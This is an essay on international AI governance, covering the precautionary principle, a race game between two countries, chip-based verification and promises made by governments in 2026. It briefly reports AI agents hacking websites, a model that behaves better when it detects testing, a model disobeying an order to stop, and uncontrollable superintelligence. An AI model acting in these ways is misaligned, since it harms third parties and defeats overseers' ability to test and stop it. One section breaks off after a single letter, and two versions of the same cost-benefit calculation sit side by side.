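Andreessen's questions are equally hard to answer for anyone who is sure that AI will stay under control. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that researchers should treat claims of safety as guesses that must survive severe tests, and that the tests should be stricter when a failure would be more serious and more permanent. Designers of commercial aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. As Navaie accepts, AI has no comparable record from which to calculate such a number, and no finite set of tests can cover everything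 a general-purpose system might do.

Current research falls far short of his standard. Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny, and he scored the papers alone. But a government that demands proof before it acts should consider that it can't get proof of safety either.

### The evidence dilemma and the precautionary principle

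In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a general version of the evidence dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they find out, too much depends on it for them to change it easily.

Rapid progress makes waiting riskier. Suppose a country needs two years to pass a law and train inspectors. If the length of task that agents can manage doubles every four to seven months, as the UN panel reported, it will grow between 11-fold and 64-fold in that time, and the inspectors will have trained to assess much less capable agents.

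Acting early can go wrong too. A government may write detailed rules that address the wrong danger or protect existing companies from competitors, and then find those rules hard to repeal.

The precautionary principle is the best-known response to this kind of uncertainty. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This mild version of the principle does not specify how likely the damage must be or how much a country should spend to prevent it.

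A stricter version of the precautionary principle requires anyone introducing a technology to show first that it is safe. Bengio's proposal for licensing frontier AI follows this approach. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the strict version, if applied consistently, forbids everything, because precautions such as delaying medical AI also have dangers. Governments therefore have to compare the dangers of a precaution with the dangers it is meant to prevent.

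### When is a precaution worth its price?

Suppose a safety measure would cost 1% of one year's world output and cut the risk of an AI disaster by a tenth. The disaster would cost ten years' output. If the risk is 5%, the measure lowers it to 4.5%. Removing a half-percentage-point chance of losing ten years' output is worth 5% of a year's output, five times what the measure costs.

Suppose a measure costs 1% of a year's output and removes a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe that would destroy ten years' output. Its expected benefit is the risk multiplied by one year's output, so the measure pays for itself only if the risk is above 1%.

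The estimates from the 2022 tournament fall on either side of that threshold. A minister who trusts the superforecasters' estimate of about 0.4% would pay 1% of a year's output for a benefit worth 0.4%. If she trusts the AI experts' 3%, the benefit is three times the cost. The two groups could agree about every current fact and care equally about future people, and still give her opposite advice. The tournament also had so few AI experts that their median could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.5% to 10%.

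If she trusts both groups equally, she should use the average, 1.7%, and buy the measure. She only needs to think that the experts might well be right.

### What the calculation hides

I

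## Whether the threat requires countries to act together, and whether they can

A government that thinks a precaution is worth its price still has to ask whether it would work if other countries did nothing. The case for global coordination is strongest when a threat meets four tests:

1. The harm crosses borders.
2. A single country that stays out of an agreement can cause it.
3. A country can't protect itself well enough by acting alone.
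4. Countries can check whether the others are complying.

When a threat passes every test except compliance, countries need an agreement but have little reason to trust it.

### Ozone and biological weapons

In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

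CFCs thin the ozone layer for everyone, wherever they are emitted. Because the harm depends on total emissions, a small country that refused to cut them couldn't do much damage, but a large one could undo much of the others' work. Acting alone helped, but not enough. American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would pay for itself in fewer skin cancers even if no other country joined, but that the United States would gain more than twice as much if others did.

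Compliance was easy to check because scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly. The Protocol also gave reluctant countries reasons to join, since members restricted trade in CFCs with outsiders and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes.

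The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 deals with a threat that meets the first three tests at least as well. An engineered disease could spread across the world from one country, and vaccines might come too late. But the convention has no inspectors, and the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. Countries negotiated for years over an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching cheats.

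Most countries seem to have kept the promise anyway, partly because biological weapons are unreliable and may infect the side that uses them. The United States had given up its own in 1969, before there was a treaty. Countries will find it much harder to give up AI, which is profitable and useful in war.

### How autonomous AI does on the tests

The answer depends on the harm. An agent that wipes its own company's database harms nobody abroad.

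Hacking by agents already crosses borders. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website and left thousands of messages on a German programming site. One careless company can cause an attack like that. Countries can do a lot to protect themselves by securing their hospitals and power stations, but they would still benefit from warning one another.

A superintelligence that nobody could stop would threaten every country, could come from any of them, and would defeat any national defence. The need for global limits is therefore greatest for this harm, although the evidence for it is the weakest.

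Some critics of AI companies think countries have less need to wait for one another than diplomats suggest. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and bar companies that ignore basic safety rules from its market.

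This is a good answer for the United States, where most of the leading developers are. It is less useful to Kenya, which can't inspect OpenAI's computers and is too small a market to put pressure on the company by threatening to shut it out. Shutting a company out of a market also limits only what it sells there, not what it builds, and unreleased models can do harm too.

### A race between two countries

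Governments face a version of the AI companies' prisoner's dilemma. An important difference is that a government can make a company pay for the damage it causes, but nobody can easily make a powerful country do the same.

Suppose countries X and Y each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. A country that races alone gains an advantage worth A, and its rival loses the same amount. If both race, these gains and losses cancel out. Each country that races also adds a probability p of a disaster in which both countries lose L.

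Racing changes X's expected result from 0 to A − pL if Y holds back, and from −A − pL to −2pL if Y races. The difference is A − pL either way, and the same is true for Y. So when A is greater than pL, both race and each ends up with −2pL, although each would have had 0 if both had held back.

As an illustration, let A be 10 and L be 1,000. Racing pays if p is below 1%. With p at 0.5%, the results are as follows (X's first, then Y's):

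| | Y holds back | Y races |
|---|---|---|
| X holds back | 0, 0 | −15, 5 |
| X races | 5, −15 | −10, −10 |

Both countries race and lose 10. They need a binding agreement to hold back, because each would gain by breaking a mere promise.

If p is 2%, a country that races alone ends up with −10. Holding back is then better for each country even without an agreement, much as cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. If a government races anyway, it's probably because it doesn't believe that p is 2%.

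Suppose X thinks p is 0.5% and Y thinks it is 2%. Y holds back out of self-interest, while X races. X expects to gain 5 from this, and Y expects to lose 30. Y can't credibly threaten to race too, because by its own estimate it would then lose 40 instead of 30. But Y could offer X something worth between 5 and 30 to stop, and both would expect to be better off. The payments under the Montreal Protocol worked similarly. A worried country could offer trade, chips or a share in the benefits of AI to a doubtful one.

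The size of the prize matters as much as the risk. If A is 100 instead of 10, racing is worthwhile until p reaches 10%. A government that shares Trump's view that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" will keep racing at a level of risk that would stop others.

The game assumes that both countries add the same risk. But a government that trusts its own companies more than its rival's may believe that winning makes everyone safer, a reason to race that many Americans find persuasive. If both governments believe this, at least one is wrong, and neither is likely to find out in time to stop racing.

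### Who would have to take part

Very few countries build frontier models. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading clusters and produced about 59 notable models in 2025, more than half the global total, according to the UN's scientific panel, as reported in Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). China is its only close rival. An agreement between the two could therefore cover most frontier development, whereas the Montreal Protocol eventually needed nearly every country.

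But the effect of such an agreement would fade. Freely downloadable models follow the best closed ones within months, and Chinese developers publish many of them. Once a model is out, anyone with enough computers can run it or train it further. MIRI's researchers guessed that if the United States and China both paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would have to agree on publishing models as well as training them, and bring in other countries before that happened.

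Some of those countries have more influence than their AI industries suggest, because the factories that make the best chips are mostly in Taiwan and depend on Dutch machines. Most have very little influence. Fudan University notes that the UN counted 118 countries that took part in none of the influential international efforts to govern AI. These countries might reasonably see a deal between two superpowers as a way for the superpowers to keep the best AI for themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced the same suspicion, and the countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons were promised help with nuclear power in return.

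### What inspectors could check

Large training runs need many chips, which inspectors can count. By a rough calculation, 10,000 Nvidia H100s working at 40% of their top speed could do 10²⁵ operations in a month, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training. They would use about as much electricity as 10,000 American homes, which is hard to hide from satellites or the power company. A hundred H100s would fit in a small room, but they would take about eight years to do the same number of operations.

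That advantage shrinks as methods improve. If better algorithms cut the computation needed threefold every year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then four years from now those hundred chips could train an equally good model in about five weeks.

Counting chips also doesn't show how they are being used. A developer can use the same data centre to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would later describe the training to inspectors, who could repeat parts of it and check whether the results matched the records. This could expose a false description, but only for chips the inspectors knew about.

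A chip's location also does not show who is using it, since a company can rent computing power abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November. An agreement that counted only the chips inside each country would miss this remote use.

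Inspectors could also run the same safety tests on every declared model. The tests wouldn't cover models that developers hid, and a model that detected that it was being tested might behave better during the tests than afterwards.

Amodei most wants to slow the automation of AI research, but how far it has gone is the hardest thing to check. METR spent 11 weeks studying this question at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and still couldn't publish much of its best evidence. Chinese and American inspectors wouldn't get that kind of access to each other's laboratories.

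Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's history only partly supports him. Its inspectors checked the nuclear sites that Iraq declared, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments then gave the agency broader powers to look for undeclared work. AI inspectors would need such powers from the start, and their job would be harder because AI systems, unlike uranium, can be copied.

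### How good the checking has to be

Verification doesn't have to catch every cheat. It has to make cheating a bad bet.

In the game with p at 0.5%, suppose X and Y have both agreed to hold back. If X cheats without getting caught, it gains 5. If Y catches X, Y starts racing too and both get −10. If the chance of getting caught is q, X can expect 5(1 − q) − 10q, or 5 − 15q, from cheating. X therefore expects to lose by cheating when q is above one-third. Inspectors with satellites and a count of chips might well catch cheating that often.

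If the prize is 100, X gets 95 from undetected cheating, and the chance of getting caught has to be above 90% to deter cheating. Y also has to find out early enough to catch up. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, as some people expect once AI improves itself, discovering the cheating afterwards would be useless.

The belief that the winner of an AI race takes everything makes an agreement seem more necessary but also harder to trust. Governments that expect AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, could accept much weaker inspections.

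### What governments have promised

Governments made several new promises about AI in the autumn of 2026. None of them legally requires any country to limit AI development.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, is the most ambitious text. It calls for mandatory tests before companies release models, shared reports of serious incidents and common standards. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could verify compliance and convene countries when AI reaches certain levels of ability. Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. Aguirre gave the number of countries as 22, which is the number of signatures.

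The United States, China, Britain and France didn't sign the call for global oversight of frontier AI models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call doesn't create an agency or set the level of AI ability that would trigger a meeting. Few of the countries that signed have a company near the frontier, so the call is mostly for others to act.

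France went further in one respect, by getting companies to sign too. On 9 November six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined the meeting. *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* doesn't list Britain or Japan among the signatories, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as one.

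The Paris promises are fairly specific. Developers are to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models and set up ways to interrupt them. The evaluations will cover loss of control, and results that aren't sensitive will go into a public collection. Governments are to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026)). But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

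The talks between the United States and China matter more, because those two countries could change the pace of development. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

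Bessent said he also wanted the US and China to agree on what the leading dangers are, and he named "uncontrollable agents" as a candidate (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). In terms of the game, these talks are about p, and they could be valuable even if neither country promises to slow down. But Bessent doesn't seem to think AI companies need a deal with China before they slow down. In the same interview he said they "can slow down anytime they want to".

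There has been little visible progress since. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the September announcement set no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would count or what information the countries would share. In mid-November the countries still hadn't made public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they pledged more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough, and China was threatening to retaliate against the new American limits on chips.

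China has called for more international coordination than the United States has. Hürriyet Daily News reported that at the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, ways to respond to emergencies and cooperation across borders, while the United States wanted countries to share good practices and build their own institutions. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control. These statements don't commit China to any limit, and a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader down. The best way to find out whether China means it would be to propose something specific, such as mutual inspections, and see how it responds.

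The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member countries but does not bind them. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027.

Britain wants to use another forum, the G20 group of large economies, which includes both the United States and China. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The proposal doesn't yet commit anyone, and the United States or China could weaken it because the G20 works by consensus. Business Quarter reported in December that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law. Global talks in general carry the risk that a government will use them as a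 reason to delay what it could do at home.

### Hotlines, shared tests and treaties

A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding, though it doesn't make racing less attractive. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government and strike back. An early warning from Washington could prevent that and would require almost nothing of either side.

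Shared tests also help countries agree about the risk. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes brings government experts together to reach a common technical understanding of the dangers and how to reduce them. If American and Chinese experts ran the same experiment and saw the same model disobey an order to stop, their governments would find it harder to hold very different estimates of the risk. Shared tests are the right remedy if countries race because they underestimate the danger, but they wouldn't help if countries agree that the risk is small and each still gains by racing.

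Only limits that countries can enforce would solve that problem, so the case for a treaty depends on whether governments would stop without one, as well as on the danger. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.5% and the prize modest has a better argument for a binding treaty than someone who thinks the risk is so high that any sensible government would stop by itself. But the people who fear AI most also want the strictest treaty, because they expect at least one government to misjudge the danger. MIRI's draft agreement, for instance, provides for action against countries that refuse to join.

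Countries can sometimes rely on an agreement without verification if cheating would gain them little. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country could check whether the other complied, but handing that decision to a machine would have gained them little. A promise not to build the most capable AI would be much harder to rely on without verification, because breaking it could bring enormous rewards.

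Weak agreements can grow into stronger ones, but they don't always. The first ozone agreement, in 1985, set no limits on CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol did so two years later. At Bletchley Park in 2023, countries including the United States and China accepted that frontier AI could pose substantial risks through misuse or what the UK government's press release called "unintended issues of control". But three years later, those two countries were still working out how to notify each other of an accident.

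Governments can move faster than that. The Soviet Union didn't tell its neighbours about the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, and Swedish workers noticed the fallout two days later. By September governments had adopted a binding convention requiring countries to promptly report a nuclear accident whose radiation could affect others, including when and where it happened. The convention was narrow and didn't require any country to give up a reactor.

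A similar convention for AI would be a realistic next step, but governments would have to decide which incidents it would cover. A rule limited to harm abroad would have covered the break-in at the Australian government website but not the attack on Hugging Face, an American company. A rule limited to serious damage might have left out both.
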